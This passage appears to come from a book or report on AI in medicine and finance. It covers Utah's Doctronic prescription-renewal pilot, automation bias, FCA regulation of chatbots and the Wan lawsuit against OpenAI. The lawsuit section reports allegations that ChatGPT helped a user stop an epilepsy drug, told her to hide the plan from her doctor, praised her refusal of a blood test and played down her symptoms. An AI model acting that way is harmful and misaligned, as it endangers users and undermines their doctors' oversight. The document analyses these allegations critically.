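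A doctor might not ask either. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an unhurried doctor who knows the patient well. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, instead compares it with a clinician who sees the patient about the renewal. He told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that such a clinician can judge whether a new headache or rash is a side effect of the medicine.

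### When a doctor has to look

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

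Under the signed terms, 250 patients spread across 190 medicines would average little more than one patient per medicine. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500, the chance that none of the first 250 patients encountered one would be 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance that none of all 1,250 patients did would be 8%. After that, a monthly sample of 5% would include only about one in 20 dangerous mistakes, and those patients would already have the pills.

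In every phase, the system must hand a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests complications, or if the database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. These rules are sensible, but the first three conditions depend on the system recognising that a case is unusual. Many people in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, and a patient who doesn't connect her dizziness with her tablets may likewise not mention it.

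Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement leaves harmed patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company. It also requires Doctronic to protect the state offices from claims arising from the pilot, so the state has taken on little of the financial risk.

The state promises not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice while the system follows the agreement. It makes a similar promise to a doctor who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request, and the state would not discipline her for that alone.

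### What happened after the launch

On 6 January, the Utah Department of Commerce described the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The agreement included a promise to share test results with the state medical board. But Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

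Eleven of the board's 14 members wrote to the state asking it to halt the pilot, because automatic renewals can miss side effects and interactions between drugs. The Associated Press dates their letter to March, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent on 21 April, dates it to 20 April. The pilot continued, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records from their regular doctors. The office weighed the advantages of access against how much information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription.

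In July, the Associated Press reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the programme. No published results from the pilot yet show how often the system makes mistakes or how often the reviewing doctors notice them.

Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care appointments. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The appointments were for new problems, so the study is weak evidence of how well the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a medicine for another 90 days.

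The pilot's measures have a related weakness. They include how often the doctor agrees with the AI, but the agreement governing the pilot doesn't specify how often is enough. A high rate could mean that the AI is excellent, or that the doctor approves everything without reading it, which would produce a rate of 100%.

### Do doctors notice when AI is wrong?

Researchers can separate these possibilities by planting errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six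 patients.

Doctors who received flawed suggestions averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores include the three patients for whom everyone got correct suggestions, so the errors may have lowered scores more in the cases where they appeared. The doctors had been trained and were free to choose whether to use AI, but the flawed suggestions still lowered their scores.

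However, the trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from automation bias. Doctors in the comparison group had correct AI answers to consult, so they may have done better than they would have without AI. A third group working without AI would have shown whether bad suggestions made doctors perform worse than usual or only deprived them of help. The trial was also small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

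Doctors can also fail to benefit when AI is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 American doctors in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

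That result doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the doctor, because someone had already examined the patients and written down the important facts, and the researchers had carefully worded the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone. In a second trial, Goh's team asked 92 doctors how to manage patients, such as which tests or treatments to choose next. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Help from an LLM can improve doctors' decisions, but neither trial showed that adding a doctor improved GPT-4's answers.

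The doctors in Pakistan lost marks when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the American doctors in the first trial gained little from a model that outscored them. Telling doctors to trust AI less might have helped the first group, but it would probably have made the second group's problem worse. Reviewers need a way to tell which answers are wrong, and an LLM's fluent explanations help little with that.

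### Why a more accurate AI can weaken review

The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's attention. If an AI makes *N* decisions, gets a share *e* of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors reach patients. In an invented example with 10,000 renewals, an error rate of 5% and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the AI makes 500 errors and 100 reach patients.

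Now suppose the company improves the AI. The reviewer finds fewer errors, comes to expect none, and reads less carefully.

| AI's error rate | Errors in 10,000 renewals | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |

The first improvement cuts the AI's errors by 60% but makes patients less safe. After the second, the AI makes 80% fewer errors than at the start, but only 20% fewer reach patients. If the company then dismissed the reviewer, 100 errors would reach patients, the same number as at the start.

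Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct answers. In the last row of the table, the reviewer catches 20 errors. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 new errors. Review would then harm more patients than it helped if all the errors were equally serious. But errors often differ in seriousness, and a reviewer who wrongly delays a vitamin but catches a dangerous dose of a blood thinner may be well worth having.

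The detection rates in the table are made up, and careful reviewers might not lose attention so quickly. A company can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by mixing known errors into her work, as airport security systems do when they show screeners images of bags with fake weapons. If she misses most of them, the company can give her fewer cases, more time, or a list of the points where the AI fails most often. The company must remove the planted errors before they reach a pharmacy.

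### Dividing the consultation

Another way to keep a doctor's review from becoming a formality is to give the doctor a real part in the consultation. In 2025, researchers at Google described a system called g-AMIE that does this. The AI interviews the patient about her symptoms and history but may not give her individual medical advice. It then writes a summary for a doctor, with a proposed diagnosis, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit all of these, and the patient receives the plan only after the doctor approves it.

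The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. They compared it with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who also had to interview the patient and leave the advice to a supervising doctor. Evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews and summaries more highly, and the final decisions were better too. The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the human clinicians weren't used to withholding advice during an interview. The actors also knew in advance what symptoms they were supposed to have, unlike real patients.

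This arrangement would suit the woman deciding about a blood thinner better than an automatic recommendation, because a doctor could see that the choice depends on her values and call her. But if the AI's summary records only that she declines treatment and omits her remark about being a burden, the doctor may approve her decision out of respect, without knowing there was a reason to question it. Haas and colleagues' test of whether a model identifies morally relevant facts therefore matters even when the model doesn't make the decision.

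### What a reviewer's signature is worth

People who favour human review often want it for more than catching errors. A doctor can understand why a remark matters, make an exception that no guideline mentions, and explain her decision to the patient, and she can lose her licence. On Hatherley's account, she could supply the motives and responsibility that software lacks, so a patient who cannot trust the AI could still trust her.

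Critics reply that a doctor's signature can be there without any of these things. At $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up Doctronic's whole $4 fee. A doctor who approves 200 renewals in an afternoon has no time to wonder why one patient has stopped mentioning her husband. The named prescriber in Utah need not make any judgement about an automated renewal or answer to the licensing authority for lending her name to it, so her name provides neither of the two benefits of human review.

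A hospital could hold a doctor fully responsible for the AI's decisions while giving her too many to read. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The patient would have someone to blame, but holding the doctor responsible would not make the advice safer, and it would protect the people who decided how much time she had from blame.

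The critics are right about signatures, but their argument is a reason to design review better. A doctor's moral understanding can affect the decision only if she sees what the patient said, has time to think about it, and can refuse without a manager complaining about her approval rate. Few renewals need that much attention. For a healthy 40-year-old's blood pressure tablets, a reliable check for drug interactions may be more useful than a quick look from a tired doctor, and automating such cases could leave her more time for the patient on a blood thinner. The difficulty in both Kenya and Utah is that a person or software must first recognise which cases need a doctor's attention.

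### Licences and labels

State law normally limits these decisions to licensed people. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that medical practitioners regard these limits as "kind of sacred", but that his department redraws them all the time. In *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin calls the pilot a significant departure from the usual state controls on medical practice.

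Utah has waived certain rules for Doctronic's AI for 12 months, rather than giving it an ordinary licence. The waiver can be extended once, by up to a year, and either the state's AI office or the company can end the arrangement at any time. The office's power to end it resembles a medical board's power to remove a licence. But Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that AI prescribers should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

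It is also unclear whether the state is the right body to decide. States license doctors, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control. Some experts told the Associated Press that it falls under the FDA's authority. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA declined to take a position and said the issue was outside its remit.

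California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed person is providing care or advice that actually comes from AI. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Lee" could break this law even if its advice was excellent. The law doesn't require the advice to be accurate, and it doesn't stop a chatbot that is open about being AI from discussing symptoms. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in 2025, when it banned AI from making therapeutic decisions or treating clients on its own.

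Utah's waiver and California's law therefore conflict less than they seem to. Utah lets an AI perform an act that normally requires a licence, while California forbids an AI from presenting itself as licensed. Doctronic must tell Utah patients that they are dealing with AI before it discusses their prescription. The same disclosure could satisfy California's law, though Doctronic would still need permission to prescribe there.

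Honest labels matter because patients reasonably take a doctor's name as a sign that a doctor has considered their case. But patients who know that a chatbot is AI still don't know whether anyone will check its decision. Utah requires disclosures about the use of AI, the patient's data and how to complain, but not about whether a doctor will review the request before the pills arrive, a month later, or never.

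## Regulated advisers and unregulated chatbots in Britain and the United States

A British saver can get the same pension advice from a financial adviser and from a chatbot, yet have very different rights if the advice is wrong. Suppose a 55-year-old woman has £80,000 in a former employer's pension and asks whether to move it into a personal pension she has seen advertised. She hopes to retire at 65. The old pension charges 0.4% a year and the new one 1%. If the investments in both grow by 5% a year before charges, moving would leave her about £7,000 worse off after ten years. The new pension would also put nearly all her money into shares, and she may have to stop work early to look after her husband, who is ill.

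### What an authorised adviser must do

With a few exceptions, it is a crime in Britain to give this kind of advice as a business without authorisation from the FCA, the financial regulator. The woman can look up the adviser's firm on a public register before she tells him anything.

The adviser must then assess what would suit her. The FCA's rules require him to ask about her finances, her goals, her knowledge of investments, and how much loss she is willing and able to bear. If he can't get the information he needs, he must not make a recommendation. These questions should bring up her husband's illness. If he recommends the new pension, he must explain in writing why it suits her and what its disadvantages are, so he would have to justify the higher charge. His firm must keep records of the assessment for at least five years.

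If she later thinks the advice was bad, she complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is still unhappy, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which costs her nothing and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. For complaints that reached it in the year from April 2025, it could order a firm to pay up to £445,000. The firm must comply if she accepts the decision.

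By then the firm may have gone out of business. If it can't pay, she can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which other financial firms fund through a levy. The scheme pays up to £85,000 per person for bad investment advice from a failed firm. It does not compensate people whose adviser gave them sound advice before the market fell.

"Fair and reasonable" is an open-ended standard, so a person at the Ombudsman has to decide what a competent adviser should have done after hearing about the husband. The British system therefore relies on human judgement both when the adviser makes the recommendation and when somebody complains about it.

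### What is missing when a chatbot answers

A general-purpose chatbot might answer her well. According to the law firm Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an AI assistant given a question about pensions and mortgages will ask about the user's income, age and attitude to risk, and tailor its answer accordingly. In her case, it might notice the higher charge and ask whether she expects to work until 65.

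But the company behind the chatbot needs no authorisation, and no financial rule obliges it to find out whether the new pension suits her. She may have the conversation in her account, but nobody had to keep a record of the reasons for the recommendation in case she complained. She can't take the company to the Ombudsman or claim from the compensation scheme, so she would have to try the courts.

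The reason is the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that the FCA supervises and those it does not. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, writes in *The Mills Review* (2026) that a firm falls inside the perimeter if it carries out a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

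The test does not depend on the technology used. A bank that uses an LLM to recommend a pension is giving regulated advice, and the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy from other companies, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports. The FCA thinks tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside the perimeter too. So the woman could get the same answer from the same LLM in her bank's app and in the LLM developer's app, but the protections for regulated advice would apply only in the bank's app.

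The reason the developer's app falls outside regulation is less clear. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than an individualised recommendation are currently outside regulation, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). That explanation covers a chatbot that describes what a personal pension is, but not one that has details of the woman's age, savings and family circumstances and tells her to move her money.

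Mills accepts that general-purpose models may give "hyper personalised recommendations" from outside the regulatory perimeter. In his glossary, he calls this "advice-like support" and defines it as support that would be regulated advice if it fell within the perimeter. In that definition, he assumes without giving a reason that the chatbot is outside the perimeter.

The "by way of business" test is a better reason to exclude chatbots. The law firm Hassans points out that a company offering a general-purpose chatbot isn't in the finance industry and never meant to act as an adviser, and that its users have not hired an adviser. But Hassans considers it an open question whether the test excludes chatbots, and Mills wants lawyers to examine it. A company that charges a monthly subscription is clearly acting commercially, and some subscribers pay partly to ask about money. The company can reply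 that it sells a tool for answering all kinds of questions, as a publisher sells encyclopaedias.

Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, doubts the FCA's conclusion. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) acknowledges legal complications but says it "deserves serious scrutiny". If recommending a pension to a subscriber is already a regulated activity, the FCA could act against the company without waiting for Parliament to change the law.

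### How many people think they are protected?

In April 2026, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 British consumers for the Mills Review. The review's summary reports that around 26% trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice. In the detailed findings, this is the share who agreed that such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. The question therefore measures whether people expect accurate answers, which is closer to reliance than to trust in Hatherley's sense.

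Only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal recourse if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The rest thought that some protection existed or didn't know. The survey covered consumers in general, although COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* presents the 40% as a share of people who use AI for advice. EconoTimes reports that in the FCA's separate survey of investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

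One consumer quoted in the review imagined losing all his money because of a chatbot's poor decision and asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?" With a general-purpose chatbot, he would bear the loss himself.

There is less evidence about how often people lose money this way. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told Mills of multiple cases in which people made poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. The review doesn't give the number of cases or the size of the losses, or compare those losses with those of people who relied on a search engine, a relative or their own guess.

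### What Mills recommended and what the FCA has done

Mills published his review in July 2026 with seven recommendations. In the first, he asks the FCA to examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, and what harm this causes. The FCA should then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills did not recommend moving the perimeter immediately.

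Mills also described a middle course. Under an existing law, the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring an activity under FCA rules without requiring the companies that do it to become fully authorised. The rules might, for example, require chatbot companies to disclose when a pension provider has paid for a recommendation, but not to assess whether the pension suits the user. In the longer term, he wants the FCA to seek stronger powers of this kind for itself.

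So far the FCA has chosen to explain the regulatory perimeter rather than move it. Legal 500 reports that Rathi is not asking for new powers for now. He told the committee that the perimeter may eventually have to shift, but that society and Parliament should decide this. Six days later Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Mills had also proposed a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money, but according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA will build on existing projects instead.

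Rusu asked AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their chatbots produce financial information or advice, but set no deadline. Disclaimers could help the many people who don't know that they have no recourse. The woman with the pension might read one and pay for an adviser. But if the same warning appears under every answer about money, she will probably stop noticing it, and even if she reads it, she will still have nobody to complain to.

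The FCA is asking chatbot companies for a kind of disclaimer that would not release an authorised firm, such as a bank, from its obligations. *The AI advice gap*, a TechRadar article by a company founder, points out that the FCA looks at the content of an answer, so small print does not turn a personal recommendation into mere information.

Alongside the speech, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for the firms it supervises. In one example of good practice, described by The Paypers, a firm kept an up-to-date list of signs of vulnerability, and its chatbot used the list to identify customers who might need a human adviser. If the list included caring for a sick relative, the chatbot would send the woman to a person who could ask about her husband. Like the volunteer on the debt helpline, it would only have to recognise the signs. The examples create no new regulatory expectations,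 as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains, and they do not cover chatbots outside the perimeter.

### The Schwab robo-adviser

Once a firm is regulated, a regulator can punish it for disloyal advice without asking what its software understood. This happened to the American brokerage Charles Schwab over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser it launched in 2015. Clients answered a questionnaire, and software divided their money between funds and cash. Schwab charged no advisory fee and advertised that there were no hidden fees.

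The software kept between 6% and about 30% of each portfolio in cash, depending on the client's attitude to risk. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Suppose a client invested $50,000 and the software held 10% of it in cash. If the bank paid her 0.3% on that $5,000 and lent it at 2.3%, Schwab would make $100 a year. If the funds returned 5%, holding the cash would leave her $235 a year worse off.

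An adviser can loyally keep some of a client's money in cash, because cash makes a portfolio safer and some clients want that. The SEC, which regulates American investment advisers, objected to what Schwab had told its clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab said that a disciplined method of building portfolios determined the amount of cash. It did not tell clients that, according to its own analyses, the cash would leave them with less money for the same risk under most market conditions. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case: a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid profits and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

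To bring this case, the SEC compared what the company knew with what the company said, and both were in documents written by people. Better moral understanding in the software might have made no difference either, since people at Schwab decided how it should treat cash. (The LLMs that recommended payday lenders also followed a company's instructions, although they could presumably have explained why such loans are harmful.)

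Enforcement was slow. A client who joined in March 2015 waited more than seven years for the settlement. The case was also relatively simple, because the conflict of interest was the same for every client and appeared in the firm's own analyses. If an LLM learned from client ratings to play down a product's charges, there might be no document showing that anyone had decided it should.

### How American firms must supervise AI

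The SEC requires registered investment advisers to have written policies designed to prevent breaches of the law, to review them at least once a year, and to appoint a chief compliance officer. An adviser that uses an LLM must therefore consider how the LLM could cause a breach and put someone in charge of preventing it, though the SEC does not prescribe a method.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. In a June 2024 notice to members, FINRA said its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker must supervise the tools it uses, including those it buys. If it uses an LLM to help with supervision, for example by searching employees' emails for misconduct, its policies should cover the model's accuracy and reliability and the quality of its data.

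Whether a person must check an AI's message before it is sent depends on how many people will receive it. If a brokerage uses an LLM to write an advertisement for thousands of customers, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it first. When a chatbot writes to a single customer, FINRA's rules may treat the message as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but doesn't have to approve in advance. The firm could read a sample of conversations afterwards, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has a general rule requiring a human to check every AI answer.

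Checking a chatbot's answers after they are sent is reasonable for questions such as how to change an address, because nobody could read every answer first without delaying the service. It is less reassuring when a chatbot tells a customer to sell her shares, since she may do so before anybody reads the advice. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 suggests that firms using AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, consider where a human should be in the loop, though the choice is still largely the firm's.

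In July 2023 the SEC proposed going further, with a rule for advisers and brokers that use technology to predict or influence what investors do. A firm would have had to identify any conflict of interest in the technology that put its own interests ahead of investors', and then remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. For example, if an app had learned to send customers encouraging messages because they traded more often afterwards, and the firm earned money from each trade, the firm would have had to change the messages.

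Industry critics objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew it, along with 13 other proposals, and said any future attempt would begin with a new proposal. Investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must still act in customers' best interest when they make recommendations. The withdrawn proposal would have required them to look for conflicts of interest that a system had acquired during training, which are easy to miss when nobody chose them.

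American law also regulates only some investment advisers. It covers people who are paid for advice about securities and are in the business of giving it, but it exempts publishers whose advice is not personal, such as newspapers. A chatbot that discusses a user's own savings fits this exemption poorly, but the developer can still argue, as in Britain, that it is not in the business of giving investment advice.

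### What would a wider perimeter cost?

Requiring every chatbot that answers such questions to meet an adviser's standards would be the simplest way to protect the woman with the pension, but Hassans considers this unworkable and expects that it would lead chatbots to refuse questions about money. This is plausible because a company that earns very little from each conversation has little reason to accept responsibility for an £80,000 pension.

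Refusals would matter because few people have an adviser. Mills cites a 2024 FCA survey in which 9% of British adults had received regulated financial advice in the past year. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% held at least three-quarters of it in cash. About £300 billion is in accounts that pay little interest. Some of these savers have good reasons for holding cash, such as a planned house purchase, so the figures don't show how many of them need advice.

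Cost explains much of the gap. Suppose an adviser charges £1,500 to review a pension. That is worth paying for the woman with £80,000, who would avoid a £7,000 mistake. For somebody with £5,000 in the same pension, the same mistake would cost only about £440 over ten years, which is less than the fee. Most of the adviser's work takes as long for a small pension as for a large one. A chatbot costs almost nothing to use, so it is useful to the people an adviser can't serve at a profit.

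The survey for the Mills Review found that people who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, to be in work and to have higher incomes. This complicates Hassans' claim that those most likely to rely on chatbots are people who could never pay for advice. Many users may still have too little saved to interest an adviser. But the poorest savers are not the main users today, so they would not be the main losers if chatbots began to refuse to give financial advice.

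Britain has tried to narrow the gap with a cheaper form of regulated help. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which recommends options to groups of people in similar circumstances. A pension company might suggest a less risky fund to customers who are 55 and plan to retire at 65. The woman would get that suggestion whether or not her husband was ill. A free chatbot can take his illness into account, and regulated firms complain that they can't compete with it on equal terms. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but Mills found the same imbalance. Mills also suggests that the FCA might later let firms use AI to give more individual help.

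The FCA has also consulted on making it easier for firms to give simplified advice. The ABI, which represents insurers and pension companies, supports the idea as a safer alternative to unregulated AI, but doubts that firms could yet offer such advice profitably on a large scale. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells behavioural finance software, doubts that chatbots will close the gap. He told Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that AI improves outcomes only if it rests on a genuine understanding of the client. The experiments on investment advice provide some support for his view, because several LLMs gave little weight to anything except the client's stated attitude to risk.

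Whether free advice without protection is better than no advice depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose 100 people who would never pay an adviser ask a chatbot about their pensions. If 70 gain £500 each, ten lose £2,000 each and the rest are unaffected, the group gains £15,000 overall. Making the chatbot refuse would prevent £20,000 of losses but also £35,000 of gains, so the group would be worse off, although the ten who lost money would have preferred it.

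Compensating those ten would cost £200 for each person who asked, and no company could pay that and keep the service free. If the chatbot harmed only one person in 100, the cost would fall to £20 per person asking, which a subscription might cover. A perimeter that made companies pay for harm would therefore be affordable only once their chatbots were fairly safe. That could be a reason to delay such a perimeter, but companies have less reason to make their chatbots safe if they never expect to pay.

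A regulator could regulate only the situations in which a company has most to gain or a user has most to lose. Hassans asks whether the regulator could first grant permission for particular products or customers, then widen it as evidence of safety builds up. The regulator could also leave general explanations unregulated but make any company that takes money from a pension provider responsible for recommending that provider's products. The person with £5,000 could still ask what a 1% charge would do to his savings, and the woman would have somebody to complain to if the advertiser had paid for the chatbot's answer. She would still have no protection if the chatbot recommended the pension by mistake.

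## The Wan lawsuit and who pays when AI advice does harm

Someone harmed by an unregulated chatbot can still sue the company behind it. On 27 October 2026, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan. She was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking the drug that controlled her seizures. No court has ruled on their claims.

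### What the parents allege

In November 2025, Amazon told Wan that it was eliminating her job. She was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech and would count against her in interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Wan's parents allege in their complaint that GPT-4o, the model she was using, gave her a plan to cut the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January. They also allege that before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her decision.

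As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, lost time and sensations like those of past seizures. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 in which she expressed concern about reducing the drug, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). On 11 February she asked about a headache, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was not dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's normal range.

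An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, which the company withdrew on 13 February, the day after she died. Rai's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* reports that OpenAI also says newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. OpenAI made these statements to the press and had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* appeared, so its likely defences have to be inferred from its arguments in other cases.

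In July 2026 Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over advice ChatGPT gave him about his recurring dizziness. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing a doctor and that he then suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs (Sen, *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*).

### Two ways to sue

To win a negligence claim, Wan's parents must prove that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting unreasonably, that the breach caused her death, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates. Nobody disputes the loss, but OpenAI can contest the other three points.

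In strict product liability, plaintiffs must prove a defect instead of carelessness. If a ladder collapses because of a bad weld, the injured customer must show that the ladder was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the factory was careless. Lawyers usually plead both strict liability and negligence. In another death case, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both theories. A jury could then find that the company sold a defective product even if it isn't convinced the company was careless.

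### Did OpenAI owe Wan a duty, and did it breach it?

In California, people generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others, which gives the parents a good starting point. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI told a federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's violent threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. But that argument concerns a duty to protect strangers from a user, whereas Wan was the user and ChatGPT allegedly gave the advice to her.

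Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents also claim ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If so, it would seem natural to hold it to a doctor's standards. But legislators wrote the licensing laws for people, and even if a court applied them to software, the parents would still have to prove that the advice caused their daughter's death.

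The parents rely partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, to argue that the company acted unreasonably. According to IBTimes UK, the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents' lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

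This is good evidence that OpenAI could make a firm rule, and it reflects badly on the company's priorities. It is weaker evidence that a firm rule about medicine would have been as easy to write. A program can compare an answer with a copyrighted novel, but the line between explaining a drug's side effects and advising a patient to stop taking it is harder to draw. The conduct alleged here, however, is well past that line. A rule against writing schedules for stopping a prescribed drug would have covered the plan, and a rule against telling patients to hide things from their doctors would have covered the advice about the appointment.

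The official label for lamotrigine calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, according to EconoTimes, and the plan took longer, at 25 days. Wan's neurologist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have taken her off the drug at all. The plan's speed may therefore be less serious than the allegations that ChatGPT helped her stop without a doctor, encouraged her to hide it, and explained away symptoms that might have been seizures.

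The parents also allege that OpenAI knew GPT-4o had weaknesses. In October 2025 the company reported that its newer model, GPT-5, was safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, but it kept the older model available, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. OpenAI can reply that the report was not about prescription drugs. But if the newer model was already available when Wan made her plan, OpenAI's statement that newer models are better helps the parents, because it suggests that a safer design was feasible.

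### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the mushroom case shows why that could be a problem for the parents. Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart like a compass.

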